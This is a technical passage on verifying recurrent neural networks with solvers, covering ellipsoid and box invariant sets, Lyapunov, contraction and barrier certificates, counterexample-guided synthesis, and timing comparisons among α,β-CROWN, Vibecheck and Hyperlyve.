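$$|a^\top h| \;\le\; \sqrt{c\; a^\top P^{-1} a}.$$

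Some state in the ellipsoid reaches this limit. Applying the formula to each unit separately gives the smallest enclosing box,

$$|h_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{c\,(P^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

For the two-unit network with weights 1 and 25 and $c = 54.4^2$, the limits are 54.4 and $54.4/5 \approx 10.9$, as in the first table. The box is a valid starting set because it contains the ellipsoid, which contains every state the network reaches. The box itself is not invariant, because from its corner $h_1$ can rise to $0.8 \times 54.4 + 10.9 + 1 \approx 55.4$, which is outside the box. A solver that tried to prove by induction that the state stays in the box would therefore fail, even though every query that starts from the box is sound.

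The enclosing box gets looser as the number of units $n$ grows. If $P$ is diagonal, $V$ equals $nc$ at each corner of the box, compared with $c$ on the surface of the ellipsoid. The box gives the same bound as the ellipsoid on any single unit, but its bound on the sum of all units, each divided by its limit, can be $\sqrt n$ times as large, a factor of 1.4 for two units, 8 for 64 and about 32 for 1,000. A ball fills 79% of its enclosing box in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. The box can be even looser for a tilted ellipsoid. If two units are always nearly equal, the ellipsoid is thin, but its box allows one of them to be large while the other is 0.

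One remedy is to keep the box and add the inequality for $a^\top h$ in the directions that the query uses, which are the rows of $W$, which determine the ReLU inputs, and the rows of $C$, which determine the outputs. This adds little computation because each direction needs only two linear inequalities and no binary variables. In the two-unit network, the inequality for the row $(0.8, 1)$ lowers the upper bound on the first ReLU's input from the box's 55.4 to 45.8, which can also serve as the constant $M$.

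Mixed-integer quadratic solvers accept the ellipsoid constraint $h^\top P h \le c$ directly. Bound propagation methods can also use the ellipsoid, because the change of variables $z = P^{1/2}h$ turns it into an $\ell_2$ ball and adds only one linear layer. Akinwande and colleagues note that Hölder's inequality gives the numerical value of linear bounds over any $\ell_p$ ball without further optimization. Their own algorithm, CLIPPER, splits its starting set into boxes, so this approach would require a verifier that splits only units.

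Another option is to use a certificate whose sets are already boxes. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) does this for LSTMs by measuring the state in the infinity norm, which is its largest absolute entry. Input-to-state stability bounds this norm by the sum of a term that depends on the starting state and fades over time, and a term that depends on the largest input. The states within such a bound form a box, which a solver can use without conversion.

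### Errors in the certificate

A solver assumes the starting set is valid, so a small numerical error in the certificate can produce a false proof. Suppose an approximate calculation gives $[0, 1.999]$ as an invariant set for network A. From that interval, the largest next state is $0.5 \times 1.999 + 1 = 1.9995$, so a solver correctly concludes that no output exceeds 1.9995 if the interval is invariant. But twelve inputs of 1 bring the output to 1.99951, so the bound is false.

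The interval has to pass a check with slack before the solver uses it. For $[0, 2.01]$, the largest next state is 2.005, which leaves 0.005 for rounding errors. For a matrix certificate, one can loosen $\gamma$ or the rate slightly and test the inequality in exact arithmetic, as with the gain of network A. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) checks its certificates with outward-rounded inequalities, which always round in the direction that makes the claim harder to prove.

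The verifier α,β-CROWN has already verified a contraction rate from *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), but only on a bounded region. Using that rate for every sequence length also requires an invariant set inside the region.

### Published combinations

The closest published systems are feedback loops in which a feed-forward network acts as the controller or as the model of the physical system. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, use the invariant set as the target of a query. Their controller has ten ReLU units, and the physical system has two state variables. (They call it a double integrator, but the matrices they print describe an oscillator.)

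The method first adjusts the last layer so that the network equals a standard linear controller near the equilibrium. Control theory then gives a seven-faced polytope around the equilibrium in which no ReLU switches. Any state that starts in this polytope stays there and converges to the equilibrium. An MILP shows that every run from a larger starting polytope is inside the small one after six steps, so linear control theory covers all later steps. A separate one-step query shows that the starting polytope is also invariant, which proves that the limits on the state hold at all times.

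The same idea extends a local certificate for a recurrent network to more starting states. The network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5h_{t-1} - 1 + u_t)$ with $|u_t| \le 0.2$ has a certificate valid only for states between 0 and 0.5. If the network starts anywhere in $[0, 1.2]$, its state is at most 1.0 after one step, 0.7 after two and 0.25 after three. A three-step query therefore proves that every such run enters the certified region, and the certificate covers all later steps. The query fails for a starting state of 1.6, because a constant input of 0.2 keeps the state there. This recurrent version is only a derivation, whereas Karg and Lucia tested theirs on one small example.

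Schwan, Jones and Kuhn's *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) starts from a baseline controller that is known to be stable but slow to compute. It uses control theory to derive a tolerance instead of a set of states. The tolerance is how far a faster network may deviate from the baseline without losing stability, and a mixed-integer quadratic program checks the worst deviation against it.

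*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the invariant set directly into a mixed-integer program. The program plans the control inputs for a ReLU network that models a vehicle, and it requires the state to stay within the set. The set is a union of small boxes, so it doesn't have to be converted from an ellipsoid. It is control invariant, which is a weaker property than the one used so far because it only guarantees that, from every state in the set, *some* allowed input keeps the network inside. This suits a controller that picks the inputs, but it does not protect against inputs that someone else picks.

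Li and colleagues compute the invariant set with interval analysis and MILP, without an SDP. They divide the state space into a grid, discard boxes from which they cannot show a way back into the set, and repeat until nothing changes. The procedure must end because the grid is finite, but with 20 intervals per variable, the grid has 160,000 boxes for four state variables and 25.6 billion for eight. They tested the method on simulated lane keeping.

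For LSTMs, researchers have used stability results to bound the state without passing the bound to a complete solver. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) uses input-to-state stability to derive an explicit bound on the reachable states, but notes that the bound may be conservative. Its safety check instead samples input sequences and computes the smallest ball that contains the resulting outputs, so the guarantee is probabilistic. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) uses an invariant set in the stability analysis. Restricting the LSTM's states to this set gives a weaker stability condition than an earlier one derived without it, so the certificate covers more networks. A solver query that starts from such a set, with the gates enclosed between planes, would replace the 2019 paper's sampling with a proof, although the enclosures could leave some requirements undecided.

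## Using a solver to check a control certificate

An SDP searches for a function of a fixed form, such as $h^\top P h$, and proves that the function satisfies an inequality for every activation that meets the chosen constraints. A solver can check the same kind of inequality on the actual network, and the function can have almost any shape. An engineer or a training program proposes the function, and the solver searches a region for a state where the inequality fails. If no such state exists, the function is a certificate for every sequence length.

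### A Lyapunov function for network C

Network C, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_{t-1})$, is stable, but no quadratic function falls at every step because a quadratic gives $-1$ and $1$ the same value. The remedy is to count negative states more heavily:

$$V(h) = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h \ge 0,\\ 3|h| & \text{if } h < 0.\end{cases}$$

A positive state $h$ leads to 0, so $V$ falls from $h$ to 0. A negative state leads to $2|h|$, so $V$ falls from $3|h|$ to $2|h|$. Since $V$ falls at every state except 0 and grows without limit as $|h|$ does, it proves that every run converges to 0.

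This function is a small ReLU network, $V(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, so a solver can encode it like any other. The solver searches for a state between −1 and 1 with $V(\mathrm{ReLU}(-2h)) \ge V(h)$. The only solution is the harmless one at $h = 0$, where both sides are 0. The two sides are equal at the equilibrium for every Lyapunov function, so a solver-based check needs some way to exclude that point.

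In network C, multiplying the state by any positive number multiplies both the next state and $V$ by the same number. It is therefore enough to check $h = 1$, where $V$ falls from 1 to 0, and $h = -1$, where it falls from 3 to 2. The same argument works for any ReLU network without biases or inputs if $V$ scales in the same way. The solver then checks only the $2n$ faces of a box around 0, and none of these faces contains the equilibrium.

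### Three inequalities as queries

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) formulates the main control certificates as queries for α,β-CROWN. In this setting, the verifier accepts only boxes as input regions. The table adapts the tutorial's conditions to a recurrent network with step function $f$, $n$ units and $m$ inputs per step. $B$ is the box, and the certificate holds on its region if the search finds no counterexample.

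| Certificate | What the solver searches for | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function $V$ | a state $h$ in $B$ with $V(h) < \rho$, for which $V(f(h)) > (1-\kappa)V(h)$ or $f(h)$ lies outside $B$ | $n$ |
| Contraction metric $M$ | a state $h$ and a small shift $\delta$ with $\Delta^\top M(f(h))\,\Delta \ge \lambda^2\, \delta^\top M(h)\,\delta$, where $\Delta = f(h+\delta) - f(h)$ | $2n$ |
| Barrier function $b$ | a state with $b(h) \ge 0$ and an allowed input $u$ with $b(f(h,u)) < 0$ | $n + m$ |

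**Lyapunov functions.** The number $\kappa$ sets the smallest fraction by which $V$ must fall at each step. The conditions on $\rho$ and $B$ are needed because a run can leave the box even while $V$ is falling. For example, in a two-unit ReLU network with no input and a recurrent weight matrix with rows $(0.8, 1)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, the function $V = |h_1| + 6|h_2|$ falls by at least 3% at every step. But the state $(1,1)$, a corner of the box with sides from −1 to 1, leads to $(1.8, 0.8)$, which is outside the box and so isn't covered by a solver check of the box alone.

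Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, handle this by keeping only the largest set $V \le \rho$ that fits inside the box. In the example, $\rho$ is 1, the value of $V$ at $(1,0)$. The query in the table allows a larger set because it requires only that the next state stay in the box. In the example, the query holds up to $\rho = 2.2$, which gives a certified set with 3.4 times the area.

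The limit $\rho$ also lets a proof succeed when the network is stable only near its equilibrium. Consider $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5h_{t-1} - 1)$ with $V = |h|$ and a box from −3 to 3. A query over the whole box fails because the state 3 leads to 3.5. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1.6$, the solver finds no counterexample, so every run that starts within 1.6 of zero converges. With $\rho = 1.7$, the solver can return $h = 1.69$, from which $V$ falls to 1.535 instead of the required 1.521. Runs from that state still converge, so the counterexample refutes the 10% rate but not stability. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the proof succeeds for $\rho$ up to 1.96, close to the true limit of 2.

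**Networks with inputs.** Most recurrent networks receive an input at every step, and then $V$ cannot fall everywhere. Li and colleagues add a term $\psi(u)$ for the size of the input and check

$$V(f(h,u)) \le (1-\kappa)V(h) + \psi(u), \qquad \psi(u) \le \nu, \qquad \nu \le \kappa\rho.$$

If $V(h) \le \rho$, the next value of $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + \kappa\rho = \rho$, so the set $V \le \rho$ is invariant as long as the next state also stays in the box. For network A, choosing $V = |h|$, $\psi = |u|$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\nu = 1$ yields $\rho = 2$, the same limit as the matrix $P$ gave earlier.

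A contraction metric measures the distance between two nearby states with a matrix $M(h)$ that may vary with the state $h$. The query needs to cover only small shifts $\delta$, because two distant states can be joined by a path of short pieces inside the region. Each piece shrinks at every step, so the whole path does too. This argument needs a connected region that no run leaves, so a Lyapunov or invariance query has to come first.

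As printed, Li and colleagues' condition includes $\delta = 0$, where both sides are zero and the strict inequality fails. A practical query must therefore exclude shifts close to zero or allow a small tolerance. If the network has an external input, which must be the same in both runs, the query has $2n + m$ variables.

**Barrier functions.** The tutorial states the barrier condition for systems in continuous time. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the condition reduces to the earlier induction check, with the set described by $b(h) \ge 0$. For network D, which had to keep $p \le 1$, the function $b = \min(1-p,\ 0.5-q)$ passes. An advantage over writing the set by hand is that $b$ can be a trained network, so the set can be curved or have several pieces.

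### Propose, check and repeat

The remaining difficulty is finding the function. Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between a learner, which proposes a function that works on a finite list of states, and a solver, which checks it on the whole region. If the solver finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the list and proposes another function. Suppose the learner looks for a Lyapunov function of the form $V(h) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h) + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for network C.

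| Round | Proposal | Counterexample | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a = 1$, $c = 1$ | $h = -1$, where $V$ rises from 1 to 2 | $c > 2a$ |
| 2 | $a = 0$, $c = 1$ | $h = 1$, where $V$ is 0 | $a > 0$ |
| 3 | $a = 1$, $c = 3$ | none | proof complete |

The certificates a learner proposes don't have to be correct, because only the solver's check counts as a proof. A poor learner wastes time, but the solver's check keeps its false certificates from being accepted.

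*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same division of labour for many kinds of requirement. A proof rule gives the conditions a function must satisfy, and a trained neural network serves as the function. For example, one can prove that a program terminates by finding a ranking function, which decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.

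The loop may never end, which Schwan and colleagues list as a drawback of methods that alternate between learning and verifying. Another drawback they list is the computation needed to find new counterexamples in every round. In the example above, two parameters were enough, and two counterexamples determined their values. A network with hundreds of weights can meet the conditions at every state on the list and still fail at a state close to one of them.

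### Mixed-integer programs

Dai and colleagues check neural Lyapunov functions with MILPs, which encode ReLU networks exactly, and note that earlier researchers used SMT solvers. Schwan and colleagues explain that MILPs suit these checks because if two functions each have an exact encoding with linear constraints and binary variables, so does their composition. The expression $V(f(h)) - V(h)$ therefore has an exact encoding whenever $V$ and $f$ do. The encoding contains the units of $V$ twice, once for the current state and once for the next.

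In the work of Dai and colleagues, $V$, the controller and the model of the physical system are all ReLU-type networks. The closed loop is then a recurrent network with several layers per step and no external input, so their method applies to such a network directly. They write

$$V(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x^\star) + |R(x - x^\star)|_1,$$

where $\phi$ is a trained network, $x^\star$ is the equilibrium and $|\cdot|_1$ adds up absolute values. The first two terms make $V$ zero at the equilibrium. On their own they would usually form a flat slope there, which becomes negative on one side. The last term adds a pointed bowl that keeps $V$ positive nearby. The function for network C has this form, with $R = 1$ and $\phi(h) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

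Dai and colleagues handle the equilibrium by having the solver maximize the violation of each condition. One program maximizes $\epsilon_1|R(x - x^\star)|_1 - V(x)$ and the other maximizes $V(f(x)) - (1-\epsilon_2)V(x)$, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small positive numbers. Both expressions are 0 at the equilibrium, so the certificate is proved if both maxima are 0, without any strict inequality. If a maximum is positive, the point that attains it is the worst counterexample, and the solver often finds others during the search.

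They compared adding the counterexamples to a training set with adjusting the weights directly, by following the gradient of the solver's optimum to reduce the worst violation. The table gives average times on relatively small regions.

| System | State variables | Growing training set | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
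| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | over 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The 948-second average excludes two runs that had not finished after six hours. On larger regions, runs took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar drone. Dai and colleagues say the MILPs are the bottleneck.

The proofs also concern the network model of the drone, and the model of the 12-variable drone was fairly inaccurate. In simulations of the original equations, $V$ sometimes rose, although the drone always reached its target. This modeling error does not arise when the proof is about a recurrent network itself.

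### α,β-CROWN and the tolerance near equilibrium

A bound-propagation verifier treats the whole expression, including $V$, the controller and the step function, as one graph of simple operations. α,β-CROWN supports operations including ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and multiplication, so the graph can contain one step of either an LSTM or a ReLU network.

The verifier first runs a gradient search for a violating state. If it finds none, it uses the same kind of branch-and-bound as the closed-loop verifiers described earlier, and it can split the box into tens of thousands of pieces. Li and colleagues recommend halving the side whose width times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest, because that side contributes most to the uncertainty.

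No amount of splitting settles the box around the equilibrium. The true maximum of $V(f(h)) - (1-\kappa)V(h)$ there is 0, so no valid upper bound can be negative. In one of the tutorial's examples, the verifier therefore has to prove only that the expression stays below 0.000001, with $\kappa = 0.1$. This gives

$$V(f(h)) < 0.9\,V(h) + 0.000001,$$

which guarantees a decrease only while $V$ is above 0.00001. For network C and the function above, the uncovered states lie between about −0.0000033 and 0.00001. The check proves that runs come that close to 0, but not that they converge to it. Scaling closes the gap for network C. If the equilibrium of another ReLU network lies inside a region where no unit switches, the network is linear there, and a quadratic function covers the rest.

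Training can make the checks easier. The verifier's bounds have gradients with respect to the weights, so a training program can improve the bounds directly instead of fitting individual counterexamples. On a planar drone, Li and colleagues report that a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. They also report that counterexample-guided training usually needs a specially designed starting point.

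### Hyperlyve: one linear region at a time

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the fact that a ReLU network is linear between its switching surfaces. Their tool lists all the regions on which $V$ is linear and makes three tests:

- $V(0) = 0$.
- $V$ is positive at every corner of every region, except at the origin. A linear function on a region with flat faces takes its minimum at a corner, so this proves that $V$ is positive everywhere else.
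- In every region, the rate at which $V$ changes along a run is negative. The slope $g$ of $V$ is constant there, so the rate is $g \cdot f(x)$, and only the dynamics $f$ remain nonlinear. The tool bounds this expression and splits the region if necessary.

In one example, a function with eight units divides a square into 16 regions, ten of which contain a violation. The tool returns a counterexample from each of those ten, which gives the learner more information than a single counterexample would.

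The third test leaves out states whose entries are all smaller than 0.000001 in absolute value. Two older tools built on the SMT solver dReal leave out larger neighbourhoods of the origin, with radii of about 0.0001 and 0.01. Hyperlyve can leave out a small region because it has to bound only $f$, whereas a verifier that treats $V$ and $f$ together also accumulates the error from $V$.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking positivity and checking decrease are both co-NP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as proving that one step of a ReLU network meets a requirement. Their proof for decrease uses quadratic dynamics, which a ReLU recurrent network does not have. The positivity result concerns only $V$, so it applies to any network. Checking a certificate of arbitrary shape is therefore hard in the worst case, but checking the matrix inequality for a given quadratic certificate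 takes polynomial time.

The next table gives the time in seconds each verifier took to check valid Lyapunov functions, all small ReLU networks. Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and the other two used a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
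|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-joint robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Training and checking together took 77 seconds for the ten-variable epidemic model and 53 minutes for the robot arm. The times in ten dimensions were short because the functions for the epidemic models had three layers of eight units and produced at most a few hundred regions.

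A second claim, that Hyperlyve lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, matches its result against only one competitor on one network, which is used for avoiding aircraft collisions. Hyperlyve took 8.0 seconds on that network, while that competitor took 1,212 and the other took 350. On the smallest networks, a competitor was sometimes faster. Hyperlyve's advantage was clearest on large networks. It finished one with 6.4 million regions in 16 minutes, while both competitors ran for more than an hour.

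The certified region also calls for care. Yarbrough and colleagues claim stability throughout the given box, but as the two-unit network showed, a run can leave a box on which $V$ decreases. Their polynomial system is an example:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2.$$

From the corner $(10,10)$ of their box, $x_1$ rises to about 8,100 before it falls, so the check on the box does not cover most of that run. An older proof shows that the system is stable from every starting point, but a check on the box alone guarantees convergence only for runs that stay inside it, such as those that start in a set $V \le \rho$ contained in the box. Some of the tools in their comparison already report sets of this kind, so the sizes of the certified regions are not directly comparable.

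### Slope ranges that tighten an SDP

Bound propagation can also help an SDP. As in the local gain bounds of Hashemi and colleagues, a limited region can narrow the range of slopes that the SDP has to cover. If a unit's slope always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the constraint for two runs becomes

$$(\Delta w - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0.$$

This is still quadratic in the differences, so the SDP barely changes, but it now covers fewer activations. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already compute the range of every activation's input because they need it to bound the activation function with lines.

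A one-unit tanh network shows how large the effect can be:

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + 3 + u_t), \qquad |u_t| \le 0.2.$$

With slopes up to 1, the distance between two runs could grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, so no certificate based on the usual constraint can prove contraction. But tanh returns a number between −1 and 1, so after the first step the value entering the unit is at least $-1.5 + 3 - 0.2 = 1.3$, where the slope of tanh is at most 0.26. At every later step, the distance between two runs with the same inputs shrinks to at most $1.5 \times 0.26 = 0.39$ of its previous value.

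Repeating the calculation with its own result gives a smaller factor. If the value entering the unit is at least 1.3, the state is at least 0.86. The next value is then at least 4.09, where the slope is about 0.001, and the factor drops to 0.002. For larger networks, one would compute the ranges, solve the SDP, use the resulting ellipsoid to shrink the region, and repeat. Each round is sound as long as the region contains every state the runs can reach.

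For a tanh network, the box with sides from −1 to 1 always serves as a first region, so no search is needed. The states of a ReLU network can grow, so it first needs an invariant set. How much the region helps depends on the input range of each unit. A tanh unit whose input can be 0 still has a largest slope of 1, as in the tank networks described earlier, so only the lower limit $\alpha$ can improve. For example, if the input stays between −1.2 and 1.2, the slope is at least 0.30, and the SDP no longer has to cover the zero function.

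### When the state is a memory

The examples in these papers have between 2 and 12 state variables, and their neural controllers compute each action from the current state alone. With a recurrent controller, the region has to cover both the physical state and the hidden state, and $V$ has to be a function of both. For the Cart Pole policies with 32 units, that would mean 36 variables instead of the four physical ones.

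This growth affects input-box splitting most. Halving each of 36 sides once gives $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, boxes. A verifier that chooses its splits well may never split along units that hardly affect the bound, so the actual number of boxes depends on how many units matter. α,β-CROWN can also split the activations instead of the input box. The search then grows with the number of units that can switch inside the region, including the units of $V$, which appear twice.

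Listing linear regions runs into the same growth. Hyperlyve accepts only smooth dynamics in continuous time, so it cannot check a ReLU recurrent network directly, but the same idea can be applied to one. On a region where $V$, $f$ and $V(f(h))$ are all linear, checking the corners is enough to decide whether both conditions hold, without computing bounds. For network C on the box from −1 to 1, the corners are −1, 0 and 1, and $V$ falls by 1 from both −1 and 1. However, with $n$ units, no bias and an invertible $W$, the step function alone has exactly $2^n$ linear regions, which is about a thousand for 10 units, a million for 20 and $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64. Every one of these regions overlaps any box around 0.

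Gated units add variables. An LSTM with 32 units has 64 state variables, 32 hidden and 32 cell, and a contraction query for it has 128 plus the inputs. The cell state does not pass through a bounded activation before the next step, so its region also has to come from a separate argument.

A controller usually needs memory when it cannot measure the full state, which control theorists call output feedback. The memory is usually an observer, a small recurrent system that estimates the physical state from the measurements. A drone with six state variables and a six-variable estimate needs a region in 12 dimensions, as many as the largest example of Dai and colleagues. Researchers have started to study output feedback. Li and colleagues take their discrete-time condition from a 2024 paper on "state and output feedback".

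After one step, every state of a simple ReLU network is nonnegative, so the solver needs to check only the nonnegative part of the box. For a symmetric box in ten dimensions, that is 1/1,024 of the volume. In network C, a quadratic function already works as a certificate on all the remaining states.
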